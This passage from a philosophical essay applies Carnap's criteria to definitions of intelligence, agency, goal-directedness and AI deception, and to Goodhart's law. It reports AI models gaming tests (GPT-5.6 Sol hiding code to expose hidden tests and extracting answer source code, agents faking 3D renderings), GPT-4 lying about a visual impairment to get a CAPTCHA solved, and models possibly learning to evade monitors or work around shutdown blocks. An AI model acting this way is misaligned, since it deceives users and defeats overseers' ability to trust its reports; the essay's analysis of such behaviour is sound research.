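The formula doesn't specify a reference machine, so Υ depends on the choice of language in the same way as Carnap's c* and Solomonoff's predictor. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. But they listed the measure as objective, saying it didn't depend on any subjective criteria.

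*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the reference machine's effect on an agent's score can be as large as one likes. Suppose that AIXI, built with an ordinary reference machine, goes left first. In some environment, going left first leads to zero reward forever, and going right first leads to the maximum reward forever. This environment is easy to program, so we can choose a new reference machine that gives it 99.9 per cent of the total weight and shares the rest among all environments in the usual proportions. On Leike and Hutter's scale from 0 to 1, this AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right and then does nothing scores at least 0.999.

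They also proved that an AIXI built with a badly chosen machine can score almost as low as possible by the original measure. This happens if the machine makes AIXI expect zero reward forever once it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine yields reasonably good rewards, AIXI never departs from it, so it never learns that the expectation was wrong. They proved as well that for any computable routine, including doing nothing, some machine gives that routine almost the highest possible score.

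A bad choice of universal machine does less harm to Solomonoff's predictor, because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted. Changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors when the sequence is computable. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad assumption can go uncorrected forever.

Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate one another, and proved that his method gives no answer. If we instead required that programs for the new machine be not much longer than programs for some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard machine. Even a small allowance for extra length could also let in a machine like the one in the example above, which adds only about ten bits to the program for each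 ordinary environment.

By Carnap's standards this is a mixed result. The measure is exact only after someone has chosen a machine, and the choice can reverse the ranking. But nobody could have proved this about the informal definition, so the formula was fruitful even in this respect. The measure also has a problem with similarity. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a long enough table, and many people would deny that a table is intelligent. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent works inside if it performs well.

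### The 2026 comparison

Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence*, from January 2026, uses Carnap's four criteria to find a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and AI systems. Chen considers six candidates: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to environments, learning efficiently, and predicting. Chen treats a candidate as inadequate if it falls badly short on any criterion. Only later research can show whether a concept is fruitful, so Chen looks for signs of fruitfulness by asking whether researchers can test for the concept at reasonable cost and whether doing well in the test means doing well in the real world. Chen gives verdicts in words and doesn't assign scores.

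Many of the individual objections are good. A developer can train a system specifically for IQ tests, so its score may reveal little about its other abilities. "Complex" is inexact, since a problem that is complex for one person may not be for another. If intelligence were learning efficiency, children would be more intelligent than adults. Of the six definitions, Chen thinks prediction does best but would count a weather forecasting system as intelligent. Chen therefore extends it and ranks the result, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, first. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

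Chen's scoring is less convincing than the objections. Carnap's exactness concerns explicit rules of use, but Chen mostly asks whether a word means the same for humans and AI systems. Chen defends the winning definition's exactness in one short paragraph on how closely it resembles human prediction, which is an argument about similarity rather than exactness. Chen also presents only the verbal form of Legg and Hutter's definition, as a kind of adaptation, and objects that adaptation neglects planning for the future. But Legg and Hutter's formula counts future rewards, and the slide shows that planning can raise an agent's score.

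The winning definition also has no rule for combining its two parts. In one of Chen's examples, two people both predict a good olive harvest, and the one who reserves the oil presses makes a fortune. She counts as more intelligent because she benefited more. But if the other person had made the better prediction, we would need to weigh his accuracy against her profit. The definition therefore can't rank two subjects when each does better on a different part.

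Chen concludes that we can't yet measure the intelligence of today's AI systems by this definition, because they can't benefit from predictions or make them without being prompted. This is a serious drawback, since the definition was meant to compare AI systems with people. Chen had rejected learning efficiency partly because it contradicted the prevailing view of how intelligent AI is, so it seems inconsistent to choose a definition that excludes AI systems altogether. The paper shows that Carnap's criteria are useful for finding faults in definitions, but don't prevent an author from judging a favoured definition more leniently than its rivals.

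### Agents as systems that would adapt

Safety researchers often draw a causal diagram of an AI system and then ask what incentives the agents in it have. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) noticed that researchers usually assumed which parts of the diagram were agents. They proposed that a system is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. They based this definition on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons.

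Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. The mouse is an agent if it adapts when we change the world and let it learn about the change over repeated trials. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice is now so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time.

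To express such changes, Kenton and colleagues add a second set of variables to the causal diagram. The ordinary variables represent what happens in one trial, such as which way the mouse goes. The new mechanism variables represent the rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse decides. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and records which others change in response. An algorithm then uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions.

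The test excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any designed plug could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The thermostat is a harder case. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy (the rule that training produces for choosing actions), because the policy no longer changes.

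This departs sharply from ordinary usage, since most researchers would call the finished policy the agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Someone worried about a system already in use, though, needs to know what it will do if its surroundings change and nobody retrains it.

Language models are hard to classify by this test. Even with fixed weights, a model may press the other button if a user tells it that two buttons have swapped functions. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can easily tell them about a change. If prompting is a legitimate way to tell a model about a change, some models with fixed weights are agents by this test and others aren't, and the same model may pass for some changes and fail for others.

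### Degrees of goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott, who worked on that test, later helped to develop an alternative. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the earlier algorithm can find an agent in a diagram with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same diagram without them. They also object that it assumes some variables represent the agent's utilities, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer where Dennett's view suggests a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, asks how much it helps to predict a system's behaviour if we suppose that it is pursuing a particular goal:

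1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with those of someone who thinks every action is equally likely. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability given to the system's action.

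Suppose the ice is gone, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can smell where it is. If the mouse goes to the cheese every time, the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is about 0.28 bits, and if it goes half the time, zero. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. If the mouse's choice made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the score would be zero however it behaved. MacDermott and colleagues prove general versions of the last two results. In their small grid-world experiments, the score fell as they made a policy more random.

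A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm scores a full bit for the goal of keeping the temperature steady. It is therefore goal-directed by this measure, though not an agent by the earlier test.

The rock's score depends on which pipes we consider. Suppose pipes come in four widths, and we treat the rock's width as a choice among the same four. If we consider only the pipe it fits, the rock scores 2 bits for the goal of blocking water, the maximum. If all four widths are equally common, it blocks one pipe in four, no more than a random choice would, and scores zero. Kenton and colleagues had made a similar criticism of an older definition, on which an agent is a system whose behaviour we can describe more briefly by mentioning its goal. A system's actual behaviour may serve a goal only by luck, so we have to vary the circumstances when measuring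 goal-directedness too.

Researchers also need to limit which goals they consider, because if every goal is allowed, a mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score for the goal of turning left.

Language models raise a further problem, since a model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. In 2025 Tom Everitt, who had worked on both definitions, and several colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They measured each model's abilities on small tasks, used the results to predict how well it could do on a larger one, and compared the prediction with what it achieved. Suppose random actions would earn 20 points and full use of the model's abilities would earn 100. A model that earns 80 has gained 60 of the 80 points available above random, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed,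 and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. But the measure concerns goals that a user sets, and a developer can't use it to tell whether a model fell short because it was pursuing some other goal.

### Is there an agent independent of how we look?

Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference that the observer chooses. They take four conditions of agency from earlier work and argue that each depends on the frame. An agent needs a boundary, but we can draw it around a thermostat alone or include the thermostat's designers. An agent must be the source of its actions, but which variable counts as the source depends on how we describe the causes. It must have a goal, but without some rule about which goals count, everything has the goal of doing whatever it does. And it must adapt, but we can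 describe the thermostat's switching as adaptation to the temperature or as one fixed rule.

The other two accounts support this argument, since they disagree about the thermostat and each depends on its user's choice of variables. But dependence on a frame need not make a concept arbitrary. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues don't offer such rules. They also don't define a frame mathematically, prove their claim or say how to choose a frame. Their argument is therefore a good reason to state one's frame, but it doesn't show that two researchers with the same purpose would choose conflicting frames.

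### How the definitions compare

Abel and colleagues make a claim about all definitions of agency instead of offering a new one, so their row in the table concerns that claim.

| Account | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Good for simple agents, but allows a giant table of moves | High, given a reference machine | AIXI has the top score; rankings depend on the machine | One short formula, with an infinite sum that nobody can compute |
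| Chen | Good for people, but excludes today's AI | Low | No theorems; suggests tests in simulated worlds | Two parts, with no rule for combining them |
| Kenton and colleagues | Good for people and rocks, poor for trained policies | High, given a causal model | An algorithm proved correct; predicts who will adapt | Short in words, but needs extra variables |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Allows degrees; a thermostat counts | High, given a model and a set of goals | No score without influence on the goal; predicts behaviour | One number, with a longer definition |
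| Abel and colleagues | Explains why people disagree about thermostats | Low until someone defines a frame | No theorems yet | Very simple |

The mathematical definitions do best on exactness, but each requires an informal choice of machine, variables or goals before anyone can use it. Carnap had to choose his basic predicates in the same way. A researcher who reports a score should therefore also report that choice.

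Alignment researchers have most reason to care about fruitfulness, because they want a definition that helps them predict dangerous behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' definition has a clear advantage over the others on this criterion. Suppose developers block one way for a system to avoid being switched off. If the system would look for another way once it learned of the block, closing one route at a time isn't enough. Researchers can use the definition to design an experiment that tests whether the system would do this.

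### Where one word needs two definitions

Carnap kept two concepts of probability because scientists needed both, and researchers may likewise need more than one concept of "agent". A developer may want to know how well a supposed goal predicts a deployed system's behaviour, which MacDermott and colleagues' score measures. If she is deciding whether to train the system further, she also needs to know how the training process would respond to a change in the rewards, and she can use Kenton and colleagues' test for that. The score and the test can give different results for a thermostat without either being wrong.

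Software engineers need a third concept. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats an agent as a unit of a computer system, with a lifecycle, a budget, some authority and a form of oversight. A script that spends a company's money every night might need all four, although it pursues no goal in any interesting sense. A training process might pass Kenton and colleagues' test without having any authority to spend money. The engineers' concept is the right one for an auditor who wants to know who authorised a payment, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether a system will work around a restriction. If a law required companies to register their "agents", its drafters would have to specify which concept they meant.

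"Intelligence" may need dividing too. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but can do less. They favour the ability to learn, which psychologists call "fluid" intelligence and already separate from "crystallized" intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and skills. Before releasing a model that no longer learns, a company mainly needs to know what the model can do now. If the model will keep learning after release, the company also needs to know how quickly the model could acquire abilities that nobody has tested.

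## When a definition becomes a target for optimisation

When zoologists adopted the term Piscis, which excludes whales, the new definition had no effect on any whale, and nobody was breeding animals to meet it. In alignment, a definition often affects which system people end up with. A developer may train a system to score well on a definition of helpfulness, or test fifty versions and release the one with the best safety score.

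Carnap's similarity requirement only requires a new definition to match the original concept in most cases. Suppose a definition of a good plan gives 999 plans out of 1,000 the score they deserve, but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is a disaster. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost certainly avoid the disaster, but someone who picks the highest-scoring plan will always choose it.

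The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the broader claim that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), optimization "amplifies slight differences" between what we say we want and what we really want.

### The simplest model

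Let V be the true value of an option and U its measured value, which is V plus a random error X. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If we select an option with a measured value of 3, what true value should we expect?

V and X have the same distribution and contribute to U in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The expected true value is therefore 1.5. In general, it is

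U × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of X).

With an error variance of 1/4 the answer would be 2.4, and with an error variance of 4 it would be 0.6.

The measure is unbiased, because its errors average zero over all the options. But only about one option in 59 scores 3 or more, and those that do tend to be both better than average and overrated by the measure. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests.

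This kind of gap does little harm. An option that scores 3 is still better on average than one that scores 2, so we should pick the option with the highest score and halve that score to estimate the option's true value.

The result depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the distribution of extreme errors determines whether optimising a measure too hard is useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

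Suppose a measure is exactly right for all but one option in 10,000, and overrates each exception by between 100 and 1,000 points. Someone who picks the highest-rated of 100 options will probably meet no exceptions, and will get a true value of about 2.5 on average. Someone who picks the highest-rated of a million will meet about a hundred exceptions and choose the most overrated one. Its true value will be about zero on average, no better than an option picked at random.

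The first measure remained useful however hard we searched, although it was wrong about every option, typically by nearly a point, while the second became useless despite being right 99.99 per cent of the time. How often a definition agrees with the old concept is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform as a target.

### When the system can influence its own score

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the effect in the normal model "regressional" and think only an exact measure can avoid it. They describe three other ways a measure can fail.

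In the extremal variant, selection leads to conditions where the measure's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may record wind speed accurately up to its design limit but read too low beyond it. In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure and changes its relationship to the goal. A teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills may raise their scores on two tests but make each score a worse predictor of the other. In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras.

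The adversarial variant can be much worse than the normal model suggests, because the error now depends on what the system does. Suppose a system with a true value of 0 finds a way to add 3 points to its own score. Halving the score gives an estimate of 1.5 instead of 0, and no other fixed correction would work for both this system and one that doesn't inflate its score. If the system can add as many points as it likes, we can't infer anything about its value from a high score. More capable systems may also be better at inflating their scores, in which case the measure fails for the systems where developers most need it.

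A system can exploit a measure without tampering with it. Manheim and Garrabrant give a short mathematical model of this, which we can illustrate with a hospital that buys whatever scores best on a checklist. A supplier knows which products the checklist overrates and which it underrates. It sets high profit margins on the overrated products and low ones on the underrated. Its average margin across the catalogue is ordinary, so an auditor who looked only at the catalogue would see nothing wrong. But the products that score well are mostly overrated, so the hospital mostly buys the ones with high margins.

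*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects. Manheim and Garrabrant partly answer the first objection by distinguishing agents who anticipate a regulator's measure from agents who respond to its incentives. The second objection matters more for alignment, because someone who thinks of Goodhart's law mainly as random error will expect a simple correction to be enough.

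*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers train a language model against a learned stand-in for quality. It set aside adversarial effects, in which the model manipulates the stand-in, because language models were not yet powerful enough to do this, but it warned that later ones might be.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one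 task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

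METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A company that wants its instructions followed has good reason to count cheating as failure. But that rule could mislead someone who wants to know what the model can do legitimately, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Discarding those attempts doesn't help much either, since it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. "Completing a task" was clear enough when models could pass the tests only by doing the work.

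METR's figures don't show that OpenAI trained the model on these particular tasks. More likely, developers train models on other tasks that a program can check, and some models learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

Reward hacking also occurs outside coding. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, tests AI systems on the kinds of jobs people advertise on freelancing websites. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, an agent given a job that called for a 3D rendering might use an image generator to fake one. The picture could look right at a glance, but the client would have no 3D model to rotate or edit.

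The center's benchmark for such behaviour put the chance of cheating at 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 per cent for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a tracker from the security company Gray Swan that found rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent over 25 scenarios. The two sets of figures aren't comparable because the tests differ, but the wide range in each suggests that a capable model won't necessarily cheat often.

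A low rate may still be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers who keep adjusting a model until their monitors stop reporting cheating are optimising for the absence of reports.

A measure can also become less representative without any cheating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, including one in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check.

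Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, which is messier. The November results fit his argument. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, so developers have improved models most on the part of "ability" that is easiest to measure.

### Extending a concept as circumstances change

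Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, and several colleagues have proposed that AI systems learn to extend concepts to new situations. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea using death, which was also one of Thomasson's examples. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Heart surgery then made it possible to stop a patient's heart without the other two following. A police robot that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and if they ever learn to repair brains, they will have to revise the definition again.

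Franklin and colleagues call this separation of features "model splintering". They call it "concept extrapolation" when the concept is extended while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Training data can hide the need for extrapolation. If every wolf in a set of photographs is on snow and every fox is on grass, a classifier may learn to distinguish white from green. One medical system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs had learned to detect the drains that doctors insert to treat them. Testing the classifier on a wolf on grass, or the medical system on an untreated patient with a collapsed lung, would have exposed the mistake.

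The proposal has two weaknesses as a response to Goodhart's law. First, "as much of its meaning as possible" restates Carnap's similarity requirement and doesn't determine which features to keep. Second, in Franklin and colleagues' main example, the change came from outside, whereas an optimising system can cause the splintering itself. In another of their examples, a system tasked with lowering carbon dioxide readings interferes with the sensors. If developers then reward the system for extending "lower emissions" in ways that people approve of, approval becomes the new target.

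Franklin and colleagues say in a footnote that only concepts people can express in mathematics don't splinter, but a formal definition doesn't prevent the problem. If we define death as a heart rate of zero for one minute, the definition will always apply to exactly the same states, and in that sense the footnote is correct. But surgery would still have made those states different from the ones that families and courts care about.

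### Saying what a metric is supposed to measure

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, apply conceptual engineering to the metrics that auditors use to assess the effects of AI. They recommend that auditors first choose a conception, which is a specific interpretation of a broad concept such as fairness, and justify that choice by what people need the concept for in that setting. The next step is to derive one or more metrics from the conception.

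Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. One metric, demographic parity, compares the share of applicants in each group who get loans. Another compares false positive rates, meaning the share of those unable to repay who get loans anyway. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group 60 could repay, in the second 30 could, and the bank can tell who they are. If it lends to exactly those 90 people, nobody defaults and both false positive rates are zero, but the approval rates are 60 and 30 per cent. To equalise the approval rates without turning away anyone who could repay, the bank would have to lend to 30 people in the second group who will default.

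Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations in which optimising for demographic parity harmed the disadvantaged group, because defaulting on a loan does borrowers so much harm. They choose between fairness metrics using the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. By that principle, a bank should track the mistake that harms borrowers most, which is giving them a loan they can't repay. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful mistake may be a missed disease, which would call for a different metric.

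This procedure would not by itself prevent Goodhart's law. A bank could equalise its false positive rates by refusing everyone, or by making more bad loans to the better-off group. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect the bank to optimise for accuracy as well, which rules out the crudest of these tricks, and they warn that a single metric can seldom capture a whole concept. The greater benefit of writing down the conception is that people can check the metric against it. If the bank has said that it is trying to improve the finances of the worst-off, an auditor can check whether a good score still goes with an improvement in those finances.

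### How much similarity to require

Carnap was right to put fruitfulness before similarity in zoology, but similarity should count for much more when people will optimise for a definition. Each case where the new definition disagrees with the old concept matters in proportion to how easily a search could find it and how much harm would follow, even if it would almost never come up in ordinary use. Developers should therefore test a definition on the options that score highest under it, not on a random sample.

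Which kind of mismatch is more dangerous depends on whether developers reward or penalise what the definition covers. If they reward plans that count as safe, overgeneration is more dangerous, because the system may find an unsafe plan that meets the definition. Undergeneration usually only excludes some good plans. If they penalise whatever counts as manipulation, undergeneration is more dangerous, because the system can learn to manipulate people in ways the definition leaves out.

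A second measure can show how large the gap has become. In the normal model, suppose we select an option because it scores 3 and then measure it again with an independent error. The second score will average 1.5, which is the correct estimate of the option's true value. This works only if nobody selects for the second score too. If developers retrain until the second test result improves, they need a third test to measure the gap.

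Definitions that people use only for reasoning don't have this problem. When a logician proves a theorem about true sentences, nobody rewards sentences for meeting Tarski's definition or searches for the one that meets it best. The definition may still be wrong in some cases, but using it this way doesn't make those cases more common. Manheim and Garrabrant mark this difference by calling a measure a "metric" once someone uses it to make decisions.

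A definition can become a target for optimisation without changing. A researcher might use MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness only to predict how systems will behave. If a regulator then refused to license systems that scored above a certain limit, developers would have a reason to look for systems that scored low, and some of those might be pursuing goals that the calculation did not include.

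## A procedure for clarifying a concept, worked through on AI deception

AI researchers already publish scores for how often models deceive people, although they don't agree on what deception is. That makes it a good concept on which to try the philosophers' methods together. Combined, they give a procedure with nine steps:

1. Say what you need the concept for.
2. List clear cases, clear non-cases and disputed ones.
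3. Check whether one word covers several concepts.
4. Write down what any acceptable definition must do, before proposing one.
5. Build at least two candidates.
6. Try to prove or predict something with each.
7. Record every counterexample and your response to it.
8. Note what the new concept loses.
9. Plan how other people will come to use it.

Much of this procedure is Brun's recipe. It adds Tarski's habit of writing the test first, Lakatos's attention to counterexamples, and the conceptual engineers' worry about whether people will adopt the new concept. The order is not strict, since a later step often exposes a mistake in an earlier one.

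### What the concept is for

Suppose a developer wants to know whether she can rely on what a model tells its testers and users. She worries most that it will mislead them when doing so serves some objective. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a reason to treat this worry separately from a chatbot's habitual flattery. Developers can measure such flattery and train the model to do less of it, but a model that misleads people strategically might also mislead whoever is doing the measuring.

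A consumer protection agency would have a different purpose. It would want fewer people to be misled, and would hardly care whether the chatbot had an objective.

### Sorting the cases

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists some documented examples of strategic deception. In one, which is among the clearest published cases, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out).

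Some cases are also clearly not deception, such as a model giving a wrong date because it never saw the right one, or writing a novel with a lying narrator. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) adds a program that tosses two coins, one to determine whether it trades on insider information and the other to determine whether it discloses this. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't disclose it, but nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

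Other cases are disputed:

- A model repeats a falsehood it learned in training.
- A model tells users what they want to hear, with no settled view on whether it is true.
- A model gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice, because developers trained it to.
- A model playing a guard assures a visiting President that all the secret documents are secure, which contradicts its instructions.

Thormann (2026) defends a definition of strategic deception partly by arguing that it fits people's intuitions and researchers' use of the term. That fit is good evidence for the clear cases, but the developer should decide the disputed ones according to her purpose.

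### One word, several concepts

Shi and colleagues imagine a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and be completing a familiar pattern. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The same false statement needs a different remedy in each case. Changing what training rewards should help if the model has learned to agree with users, whereas an objective served by false beliefs needs to be constrained directly.

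Smith and colleagues draw a similar distinction from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think.

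There is some evidence for this variety inside language models. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect deception from a model's internal activity and tested them on ten sets of examples. They scored each classifier by how often it rated a deceptive response above an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. A generic classifier averaged 0.69, the best single one 0.72, and classifiers matched to each kind of deception 0.80. The last figure is inflated because they chose the best match after seeing the results. Needing several detectors also doesn't prove that there are several concepts, just as doctors use different tests for a broken arm and a broken rib even though both are fractures.

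The better reason to separate the concepts is that the remedies differ. The developer needs a concept of strategic deception, and the agency needs a broader concept of misleading output.

### Conditions before definitions

Given her purpose, the developer could require the following of any definition of strategic deception:

1. It excludes honest mistakes, however many people they mislead.
2. It excludes the program that tosses coins.
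3. It can cover true statements and silence, since both can mislead.
4. It can cover an attempt that fails, because she wants to know what the model would do to someone more trusting.
5. Two people who apply it to the same evidence usually reach the same verdict.

Research on AI deception often neglects deception through omission or through true but misleading statements. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for invented content, but only nine test for omission and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

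### Three candidates

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. They first give a model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. Then they ask it a neutral question about the same claim three times to find out what it believes, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

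Suppose a model writes a press statement that puts the US poverty rate in 2020 below 5 per cent. If it correctly says "above 5 per cent" when asked neutrally, it has lied in the press statement. If it says "below 5 per cent" both times, it is honest but inaccurate. None of the benchmark's 1,500 examples tests for omission. Instead of checking intent, Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone.

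In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed the second candidate, a causal definition that *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) still uses. S deceives T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S doesn't believe it. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It intends a result if it would have been willing to act differently had that result been guaranteed.

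*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates this with a game that we can describe as a war. An army is strong with probability 0.9, and only the army knows whether it is. It defends or retreats, and an enemy who wants to attack only a weak army sees this and decides whether to attack. The army gets 2 points if the enemy stays away, and 1 point, whether or not the enemy attacks, for doing what suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). If a weak army retreats, the enemy attacks and the army gets 1 point. If it defends, the enemy takes it for a strong army and stays away, so it gets 2.

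The weak army meets all three conditions:

- It intends to keep the enemy away. If the enemy were certain to stay away, it would retreat and get 3 points.
- The enemy acts as though the army were strong, which is false.
- The army doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way.

By the same reasoning, the army doesn't believe it is weak, although it has seen that it is. This is an odd account of belief, but a useful one, because someone who says whatever works, without caring whether it is true, can still count as a deceiver. A comment on the LessWrong post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* uses this kind of bullshitting to question whether searching for knowing lies would catch all strategic deception.

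*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tests models without using the concepts of belief or intention. In its audit at Microsoft, a model fails if it commits itself to a claim that conflicts with a stated body of evidence or goes beyond what that evidence supports.

| Case | MASK | Causal definition | Microsoft audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a falsehood that it believes | No | No | Yes, if the evidence contradicts it |
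| Says what the user wants to hear, with no settled view | No | Yes, if the user falsely believes it and the aim is to influence them | Yes, if the evidence doesn't support it |
| Misleads with a true statement | No | Yes, if intentional | Yes, if it implies too much |
| Gives Alice wrong answers from a trained reflex | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells a deliberate lie that nobody believes | Yes | No | Yes |

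### A falsehood learned in training

The first row of the table depends on knowing what the model believes. Suppose developers train a model on invented articles saying that a bridge has closed. If the model says the bridge is closed when asked directly, and also sends drivers another way, it believes the claim by both MASK's test and the causal definition, so it is mistaken rather than deceptive. The Microsoft audit would still mark the answer as a failure if the evidence showed that the bridge was open, which is the right result for the agency.

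But the model might say that the bridge is closed and still route drivers over it. On MASK's approach, this inconsistency suggests that the model has no belief about whether the bridge is closed, so it hasn't lied. By the causal definition, the model doesn't believe the bridge is closed, and whether it is deceiving anyone depends on whether it says so to influence someone's decision.

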